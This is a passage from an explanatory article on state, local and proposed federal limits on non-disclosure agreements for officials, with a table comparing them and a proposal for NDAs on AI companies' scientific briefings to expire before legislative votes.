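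California has gone further for its own legislators. A 2025 law, Assembly Bill 1370, bans NDAs on drafting, negotiating or discussing legislation, which is narrower than the general ban Type Investigations describes. The law could apply if an AI company asked a legislator to sign an NDA before telling her about a result relevant to her bill, but it probably wouldn't cover a general demonstration of a new model.

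| Measure | Whom it restricts | Status in December 2026 | Would it cover a briefing on a scientific result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Data Center NDAs Act | Members of Congress | Proposed in August | No |
| Raskin's letters | Nobody | Inquiry under way | No |
| Pennsylvania order | Agencies under the governor | Signed in August | No |
| Delaware SB 312 | State agencies and local governments | Cleared the legislature in June | No |
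| North Dakota SB 2406 | Companies that need permits | Went before a special session in September | Only as part of an industrial project |
| Pima County policy | The county | Adopted | Only if the county must vote on a related project |
| California AB 1370 | State legislators | Law | Only if the NDA concerns legislation |

Big Rapids Township, Michigan, may have the broadest rule. Its trustees barred employees and elected officials from signing NDAs on any matter of public interest or taxpayer funding. The rule would cover a scientific briefing from an AI company, though the township is unlikely to receive many.

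Congress could adapt Pima County's rule to scientific claims. If a company wanted legislators to rely on an unpublished result, its NDA would have to expire 90 days before the vote, except for details that would help someone cause serious harm. The congresswoman could then take the claim about power stations to a computer scientist while there was still time to change the bill.
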